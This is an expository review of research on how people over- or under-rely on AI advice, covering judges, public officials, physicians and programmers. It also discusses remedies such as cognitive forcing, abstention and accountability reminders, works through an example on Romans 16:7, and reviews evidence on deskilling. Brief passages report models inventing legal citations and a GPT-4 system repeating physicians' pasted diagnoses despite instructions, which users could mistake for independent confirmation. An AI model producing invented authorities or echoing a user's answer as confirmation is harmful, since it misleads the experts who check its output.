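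In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60 per cent of prompts to ask for information and about a fifth to have JudgeGPT write up or edit something they had already settled. In another fifth, they handed over substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from them. Judges were delegating interpretive judgement in this last group, but not necessarily over-relying on JudgeGPT, because the logs do not show what they did with the answers. The specific training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where it is more likely to invent answers.

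None of these trials gave lawyers or judges deliberately wrong advice and counted how often they followed it. User surveys cannot measure this either. In the Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project* (2026), 89 per cent of responding judges wanted to keep their AI tools, but both careful and careless users could give that answer.

### Public officials and selective adherence

Research on public officials has come closer to that test, and the results are less alarming than those from cockpits. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about renewing teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, alongside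 other information that could contradict it.

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's three Dutch experiments, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But their test was stricter than Skitka's, which compared students who had an aid with students who had none. Someone who follows bad advice as readily from a colleague as from a machine would show no automation bias in the Dutch experiments, but would still make the wrong decision.

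The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. People were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when the teacher's name suggested a minority background, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants did not show this pattern in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Their explanation is plausible, but they could not confirm it because they had not tested civil servants before the scandal.

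Later work supports the broader idea. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. The experiment is not an exact replication, because it tested agreement with an officer's judgement of a case rather than with a stereotype. Albright (2019) found a similar pattern in real bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

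Selective adherence is hard to spot in a single decision because officials give a reason for every override. A supervisor can spot it by comparing how often officials reject the same advice for different groups. A religious court could compare how often its judges reject a system's suggested readings when those readings are stricter than the judges' own views and when they are more lenient.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied errors in a risk-scoring tool in real use. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers later calculated the correct scores, so they could study the fault much like an experiment with deliberately planted errors.

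The workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the scores, so they were using them. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. The result does not show that every override was right, and the "correct" score was only a prediction.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied four years of decisions in the same county. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children in the share of reports selected for investigation, and the workers reduced it to 9. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for things the algorithm could not take into account. Discretion therefore reduced a racial gap in this county, whereas in Kentucky it created a difference in treatment.

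### When experts reject good advice

An expert who overrides a system may be showing good judgement or under-reliance, depending on the quality of the advice. *Your Honor* (Conzo, 2026) discusses a trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which American judges making bail decisions saw an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases and not in others. The assessments did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judges. Urging those judges to defer more could therefore have made their decisions worse.

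Experts often do worse when they ignore good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, review research in which professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. They conclude that the main cause is confidence in one's own competence. Experts are especially likely to reject correct advice when it contradicts an opinion they already hold.

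Effort also affects how much people rely on AI advice. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the series went on, although it was always sound. Weighing each recommendation against their own view seems to have tired them. When the AI advised on only some of the decisions, these participants accepted more of the advice they got, while self-described novices tended to accept less. The participants rated their own expertise, so the result may not apply to judges.

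The habit continues when people get no feedback. Nobody told the participants who had been right, and a judge or theologian may never find out either. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists' lower reliance could mean these pathologists made too little use of accurate advice. In an office, the sign to look for is an expert who rejects suggestions without opening the sources behind them, and so checks no more than a colleague who accepts everything.

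The same person can also rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Romeo and Conti cite research in which people who were confident in their own judgement and knew little about how AI works relied too much on models that confirmed their biases and too little on models that might have corrected them.

### Why texts differ from alarms and images

Pilots shut down healthy engines and radiologists accepted wrong grades, but call workers often resisted wrong scores. Four features of their work may help explain the difference.

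| | Engine-fire alert | Suggested mammogram grade | Chatbot's citation | Child-welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Very short | Short | Often days | A call and some research |
| Evidence against it | Other instruments in view | The image on the screen | In another database or a long judgment | The caller's account and family records |
| Opinion before the advice | None about the fire | Usually none | Often a conclusion the client needs | Usually a view of the family |
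| Form of the advice | Warning | Grade | Finished prose | Number |

Lack of time explains less over-reliance than it seems to. The lawyers in Mata had weeks, and the solicitor in the Qatari bank case could have looked up all 45 citations in an afternoon. But lawyers have other work in the days before a deadline, and Liu and colleagues list several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. Experience is little help without time to use it. Midwest Frontier AI mentions a US prosecutor with a 30-year career who resigned in 2026 after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing.

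Contrary evidence probably matters more. A call worker has heard the caller before seeing the score, so a wrong score may conflict with what the caller said. A lawyer or judge reading an invented precedent has no such evidence until someone searches for the case. A misdescribed precedent is harder to catch, because the search finds a real case and only a careful reading reveals the error. The pilots still made mistakes with contrary evidence in plain view, but they had heard the alert first.

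Prior beliefs can help or hinder an expert in spotting a model's errors. They helped the call workers notice that a score did not fit the family. A lawyer, by contrast, starts with the result a client wants and asks for authority to support it, so the lawyer may be least inclined to doubt an invented authority when it helps the client. Judges do not have clients, but *Man and machine* (2026) collects research that has found confirmation bias and anchoring in their decisions even without AI. A judge who has reached a tentative reading before consulting a model may therefore question the model's answer closely only when it disagrees with that reading.

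The form of the advice affects how much work it takes to reject it. A call worker can ignore a score they distrust and still have all the notes from the call, but a lawyer who distrusts a paragraph of finished argument has to find another authority and rewrite the paragraph.

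## Arranging the work so that the expert's judgement stays independent

A lawyer can reject an AI's finished paragraph more easily if they have already written their own argument, and an office can arrange the work so that they have. It can decide whether the person or the AI reads a case first, what the AI shows, when it should give no answer and who checks the result. Researchers have tested all these choices, but mostly on doctors and people doing short tasks online, so anyone who works with texts has to extrapolate from those results.

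### Who reads first

People who see advice before forming their own view tend to start from the advice. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept advice, such as recording their own answer. In the best-known test, Buçinca and colleagues (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 participants photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

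| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Named the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people follow wrong advice less often, but it hardly changed their overall accuracy, because they seem to have accepted good advice less often too. The table implies that people under cognitive forcing were right on about 67 per cent of the meals where the AI was right, compared with about 72 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once. When the AI was wrong, people who worked without it were the most accurate.

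Participants found the system more complex with cognitive forcing. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an office should not choose an arrangement based on staff preference. Cognitive forcing most helped people who enjoy hard thinking, who may already need less help than others.

A trial with doctors gives less support to the rule that people should make their own reading before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

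Physicians scored 75 per cent on average with conventional resources, 82 per cent after revising their answers in light of the AI's analysis, and 85 per cent when they saw that analysis first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's analysis first raised scores by a significant 8.9 points. The AI alone outscored unaided physicians, so starting from its answer was usually an advantage. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's analysis, and experiments that did plant errors suggest that the advantage would shrink or reverse on cases the AI got wrong.

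The order also affects the AI. In a sample of cases where the physician went first and pasted in their answers, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the physician's answers, but it sometimes repeated them. A physician could easily mistake that repetition for confirmation. The expert and the AI should therefore work on the case separately, and the expert should leave their own reading out of the question they put to the AI.

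The step that makes people think can also come after the AI has answered. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, participants answered questions about what the plan took for granted, questions about what would happen if a key step changed, both sets, or neither. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the work feel harder. Combining the two sets may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, which is another reason to distrust users' preferences.

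A canon lawyer could test an AI's reading in the same way. If the reading is correct only when the decree is addressed to bishops, the lawyer can check who it is addressed to before considering the rest of the argument.

### What the AI shows

Explanations often make bad advice more persuasive, although they are meant to expose it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a fictitious language model's answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding links to sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained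 a contradiction. Adding either an explanation or sources made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the answer easy to check. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations instead show what influenced the AI. Highlighting the words that made it judge a hotel review fake, for example, doesn't show whether the review is fake.

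Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the answer, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, this happened only three times, and in those three it also happened without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so hindsight may have made the pattern neater. Still, their account explains why links to sources helped in Kim's experiment.

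It also suggests asking an AI for exact quotations from a disputed text, in the original language and with their locations, because the expert can check these quickly. A longer argument for a reading takes more work to check and may only be more convincing. Even with a perfect set of quotations, the expert cannot verify the choice between two defensible readings, and Fok and Weld accept that some problems have no verifiable answer.

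*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that people gained more from the AI when it explained itself. This seems to favour explanations, but it is also consistent with Kim's results, because if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their average score, even on tasks where they never check it.

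### Confidence cues and the 2026 nudge trial

People can use a confidence cue to decide which answers to examine closely, but showing the AI's own confidence made no detectable difference in Buçinca's experiment. The same system also produces both the AI's confidence and its mistakes, so its confidence may be high when the answer is wrong.

Qazi and colleagues drew the cue from other models. In a 2025 trial, they had found that flawed advice lowered AI-trained physicians' scores by 14 points. In June 2026 they posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of a remedy with 72 physicians. Participants needed at least 10 hours of training in language models, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

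Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw two cues. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, so that physicians would know roughly how often to expect mistakes. The second showed an accuracy rating for each case's recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families, with a red, amber or green light.

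Reviewers marked the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show whether the traffic light would have worked alone.

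The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would in daily use. Another model can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound recommendation, but is less likely to spot a mistake it would have made itself. This is a serious limitation for interpreting texts, because models can all miss the same minority reading, as they did with the Thai bar exam. An office could still use the traffic light for matters of fact, such as whether a quotation is accurate, provided people also open some of the sources marked green.

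### When the AI stays silent

An AI system can abstain, or decline to advise, on some cases. This spares people its least reliable advice and gives them less to evaluate. The finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues measured how abstention itself affects users, separately from any effect on the quality of advice. For 242 of the 455 participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the eight decisions, chosen at random. The rest received advice every time. Everyone then received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

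| Participants | Accepted advice: AI always advised | Accepted advice: AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as more expert (top 30 per cent) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effects differed significantly between the two groups, although the small fall among less confident participants could be due to chance. A senior judge who has stopped paying attention to a system's frequent advice might therefore pay more attention if it advised less often, but a trainee might lose help they wanted.

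Accepting more advice is not always an improvement. Each question had two good options, so some participants exchanged one good answer for another. The advice was always sound, so the study did not test whether participants who rated themselves as experts would also accept more wrong advice. An office should check this before relying on abstention to make its experts more receptive.

The AI must also show when it has abstained. Otherwise people may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, as Skitka's students seem to have done. If a legal tool finds no reliable answer about a clause, it should report that in its summary rather than leave the clause unmarked. For a disputed verse, a system can list the readings and who holds them without choosing one.

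### Who checks

Adding a second person did not reduce errors in a further experiment with the cockpit simulation, described in Skitka's report to NASA. In the experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the gauges and map. Pairs missed about as many unannounced events and followed about as many wrong recommendations as students working alone.

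The second student also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties, so pairs without that extra work might have performed better. But a colleague who reviews an AI-assisted ruling usually has other work too. Each person may also relax because someone else is watching, an effect psychologists call social loafing. A reviewer who sees the AI's reading and a colleague's approval has two reasons to agree before opening the text. It is safer to give the reviewer the text and the question first, and the proposed reading only after they have written their own.

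The same experiment tested three kinds of training. One group of students learned only that they could check the aid's recommendations, a second learned that they must check them, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.31 for the second group and 3.84 for the first. None of the training reduced missed events. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation had no effect on either kind of error, which suggests that the warnings under chatbots' answers may not help much either.

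Telling people that they will answer for the result has had mixed effects. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues held some professional pilots accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but the feeling may not have been the cause, since a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

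The timing of a reminder about responsibility may matter more than how much responsibility it gives people. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 Chinese physicians diagnose 10 written cases, see GPT-5.2's advice and then decide whether to revise their diagnoses.

| What the physicians learned about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
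|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| They bore all of it | 59.6% |
| They shared it equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminders appeared when they disagreed with the AI | 71.7% |

The reminders improved accuracy significantly, while the drop in accuracy with shared responsibility could be due to chance. Physicians in both groups revised more diagnoses than those in the other groups, yet their accuracy moved in opposite directions. The reminders therefore seem to have helped physicians choose which diagnoses to revise, rather than just making them agree with the AI more. Each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu warn that people may learn to ignore reminders they see every day.

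The reminders also miss mistakes that the person and the AI share, because they appear only when the two disagree. An office that adopts them should still review a random sample of cases in which the two agreed.

### When a human check lowers accuracy

All of these remedies assume that a person should have the final say. The strongest objection is that a person who checks a better system may make its answers worse. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from that review in which people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent.

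The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations, a common scale for comparing different tests. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who know the task well can probably recognise the AI's good suggestions and reject its bad ones, while those who are weaker than the AI often cannot tell which of its answers need correcting.

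Simple arithmetic shows how demanding it is to check an AI's answers. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a checker corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but wrongly changes a share *s* of its right ones.

Change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a checker who corrects 40 per cent of its wrong answers but changes 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones lowers accuracy to about 92 per cent. To break even, the checker would have to correct wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which they spoil right ones, compared with 9 times if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. As systems improve, checkers must therefore be more selective about overruling them. Requiring checkers to cite specific contrary evidence before they overrule the AI should help by making it harder to reject a right answer on a hunch.

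In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic scores, although GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for physicians using conventional resources. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and they credit their physicians' larger gains to the way their system compared the physician's analysis with the AI's. The system may explain the gains, but their physicians also had more experience with AI, as only 8 per cent had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial. Even with the new design, the physicians averaged 82 to 85 per cent and the AI alone averaged 87 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

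The October 2026 results in *AutoAnalysis* show the same pattern with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, however, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of them with models that are now well behind the best, and newer models will outperform the people checking them more often.

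In diagnosis, this is a good reason to let the AI decide some cases. The trials overstate its ability, though, because somebody had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis* cites a study in which an AI's accuracy fell from as much as 82 per cent to 63 per cent when it had to interview the patient itself.

Nobody can calculate *a* for a disputed text, because there is no agreed set of right answers. The objection still applies to parts of the work that have right answers, such as parsing a verb or finding parallel passages, where a careless human correction can do damage. But it cannot show that an AI should choose between two defensible readings. Where only a judge or a bishop can give a binding ruling, the office has to make human review as good as it can, even if the AI alone would score higher.

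### Dividing whole cases

An office can also avoid the problem by giving some cases entirely to the AI and the rest to people, so that nobody has to decide when to overrule the AI. Suppose 80 of 100 cases are routine and 20 are unusual. The AI is right on 97 per cent of the routine cases and 60 per cent of the unusual ones, while the expert is right on 88 per cent and 80 per cent. The AI alone would get about 90 cases right, and the expert alone about 86. If the AI takes the routine cases and the expert takes the unusual ones, together they would get about 94 right.

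The method works only if someone can sort the cases beforehand. A case that looks routine may contain a fact that makes it unusual, and no person will see that fact. The office should therefore send a random sample of routine cases to experts who do not know the AI's answers, and move a category of cases back to people if too many of the AI's answers in that category are wrong.

Breast screening has tested a partial division of cases between software and radiologists. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, software sent most mammograms to one radiologist instead of the usual two and kept two for those with the highest risk. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers. The division was partial because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

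A fatwa office could let an AI answer questions about prayer times and keep every question about divorce for a mufti. A court could let an AI handle filing deadlines and keep disputed clauses for a judge. Disputed cases need interpretive judgement, so any division of work with the AI has to be between tasks within a case. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may explain the result.

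### A worked example: Romans 16:7

In Romans 16:7 Paul greets Andronicus and Junia and calls them *episēmoi en tois apostolois*. The New International Version translates this as "outstanding among the apostles", which makes Junia an apostle, while the English Standard Version has "well known to the apostles", which doesn't. The difference matters a great deal to churches that disagree about women's ministry. The following procedure, for a pastor who reads some Greek, combines steps from the trials above, though no trial tested the whole sequence.

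Before opening any AI tool, the pastor writes down a reading, the reasons for it and how confident they are. Suppose they choose "outstanding among". Their reasons might be that the Greek *en* with a plural noun often means "among", and that John Chrysostom, a fourth-century preacher whose own language was Greek, praised Junia as worthy of the title of apostle. The pastor also notes that a clear example of someone described as *episēmos en* a group of people they don't belong to would count against the reading.

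Next, the pastor starts a new conversation and asks the AI for the strongest case for "well known to the apostles", with the exact words and location of every source. They don't mention their own reading, because the AI might tailor its answer to it. The pastor uses the answer to find sources. Its persuasiveness is no evidence that the side is right, because the AI will argue whichever side they request.

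They then open each source. If the AI cites the three below, the results might look like this.

| Source | What the pastor finds | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Burer and Wallace, an article from 2001 | It argues that this construction normally means "well known to" | Real scholarly support, but it depends on the examples |
| Euripides, *Hippolytus*, line 103 | Aphrodite is *episēmos* among mortals, and she is not a mortal | A clear example, though from a poem nearly five centuries older |
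| Psalms of Solomon 2:6 | The word describes captives among the nations, but may be a noun meaning a mark or brand | Closer in date, but weaker than a summary would suggest |

If the pastor can't find a source, they remove every argument that depends on it. They also look for evidence for the other side, which they hadn't asked the AI to provide. For example, in one of Lucian's *Dialogues of the Dead*, a speaker uses the same adjective with *en* to describe the most distinguished members of a group of travellers, and they clearly belong to the group. The pastor may also find arguments that Junia was really a man called Junias, but these don't affect what the phrase means.

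Finally, the pastor records what changed and why. The entry might say that the pastor still prefers "outstanding among" but has gone from nearly certain to fairly confident, because Euripides shows that the other sense is possible. It might add that the pastor gave the Psalms of Solomon little weight because of the grammar, and that the sermon will mention both translations. A colleague reviewing the work should read the Greek and write down their own interpretation before seeing this entry.

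This process could take an hour or more, so it makes sense for a verse that divides a congregation, but not for every greeting in the chapter. The records become more useful as they accumulate. A pastor whose records show no changes may not be taking the opposing case seriously. One who nearly always changes sides is probably just accepting the last argument they read, since the AI argues against whatever they wrote first.

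## Keeping the skill to interpret without AI

The procedure for Romans 16:7 works only because the pastor reads some Greek. A pastor who reads no Greek could still look up line 103 of the *Hippolytus*, but would have to ask an AI system whether the line supports the AI's argument.

The earlier arithmetic for a human check shows that fading skill can make the check harmful. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, and a checker corrects half of its wrong answers and spoils 3 per cent of its right ones. The check raises accuracy to 92.3 per cent. If the checker's skill fades and they correct only a quarter of the errors, accuracy drops to 89.8 per cent, slightly worse than with no check. The office may not notice, because the checker's decline is hard to see when the system is right, just as Dratsch's beginners looked as skilled as veterans whenever the suggested grade was right.

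Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish decision support from decision substitution. They argue that if a recommendation is too complex for any clinician to assess in a reasonable time, the system has made the decision, even if the vendor calls it decision support. The system also makes the decision when the recommendation is simple but the person using it no longer knows how to assess it.

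### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A judge who read case files for twenty years and then switched to AI summaries may lose the ability to spot an unusual document, while a clerk who started with summaries never developed it. Deskilling covers both cases, although some medical papers, such as *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, define it as the loss of competence a person already had. Leo XIV's comparison of the brain to a muscle fits the judge better than the clerk. The judge may also remember what a careful reading involves and notice that something is missing, but the clerk has no such experience to compare the summary with.

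*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes using a skill from forming one, and notes that the same person can be doing both in different subjects. For example, a professor of Hebrew who takes up Syriac is a beginner in Syriac. The evidence on lost skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, and the evidence on skills never acquired mainly from students and programmers.

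### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking possible growths in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

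The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell in all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

The study was observational, and other things changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. These patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture, and the doctors may have been busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. The drop was also largest in the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those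 rates had been high partly by luck.

In examinations with AI during the second period, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent before AI arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. Since AI usually raises detection, the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the doctors had come to rely on AI and were less focused without it. If so, trials that compare examinations with and without AI may overstate its benefit, because the doctors' performance without AI has already declined.

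Even if that explanation is right, three months seems too short to destroy a skill built over 27 years. The doctors more likely paid less attention on days without AI, which is a problem for patients but probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

### Later colonoscopy studies

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect lasts. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

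| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced doctors improved with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained once the AI was removed. They had not lost skill, but there was no clear sign that they had learned anything.

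For the experienced doctors, the interval rules out a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline confined to the smallest polyps. And the two studies addressed different questions, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary.

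A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in that respect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could mask a loss of skill. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the rooms without AI. It attributes this to AI drawing doctors' attention to trivial growths. That would be a concern about AI while it is on, but it is not evidence of lost skill.

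Together, the three studies make it plausible that experts become less careful when they switch between working with AI and without it. They provide little evidence that experts lose the underlying ability, at least within a few years.

### Experiments on learning with AI

There is stronger evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill, because researchers have randomly assigned learners to work with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

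According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to supervise an AI system. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for the AI group, and had to fix them themselves.

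Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
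| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The programmers who learned were those who had asked for explanations, whether or not AI also wrote their code. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference. But the groups were tiny, and because the programmers chose how to use AI, those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

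*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with fractions. People who mostly asked AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of problems without it, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints and 77 per cent for a group that never had AI. All had done about equally well on an easy test beforehand. But people who had AI and chose not to use it solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the group without access, which suggests that the easy test had missed differences in ability or motivation.

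The strongest test comparing hints with answers is a trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan describes. The researchers chose which of about 1,000 high-school mathematics students received each kind of help. An ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered their scores in a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent, with no detectable harm to exam scores.

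AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On tests taken without AI, those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, and they spent more of their time reading. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays, but they had no advantage when they wrote another essay without AI a week later.

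The students' incentives may explain part of the difference. Contractor and Reyes told the students they would have to show what they had learned, and paid them partly by results. Shen and Tamkin paid their programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, which is more like the situation of a clerk with forty files to clear by Friday.

### Source languages, sermons and case files

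None of these experiments involved learning Greek, a preacher's weekly work or a lawyer's case file, so applying their results to interpretation is extrapolation.

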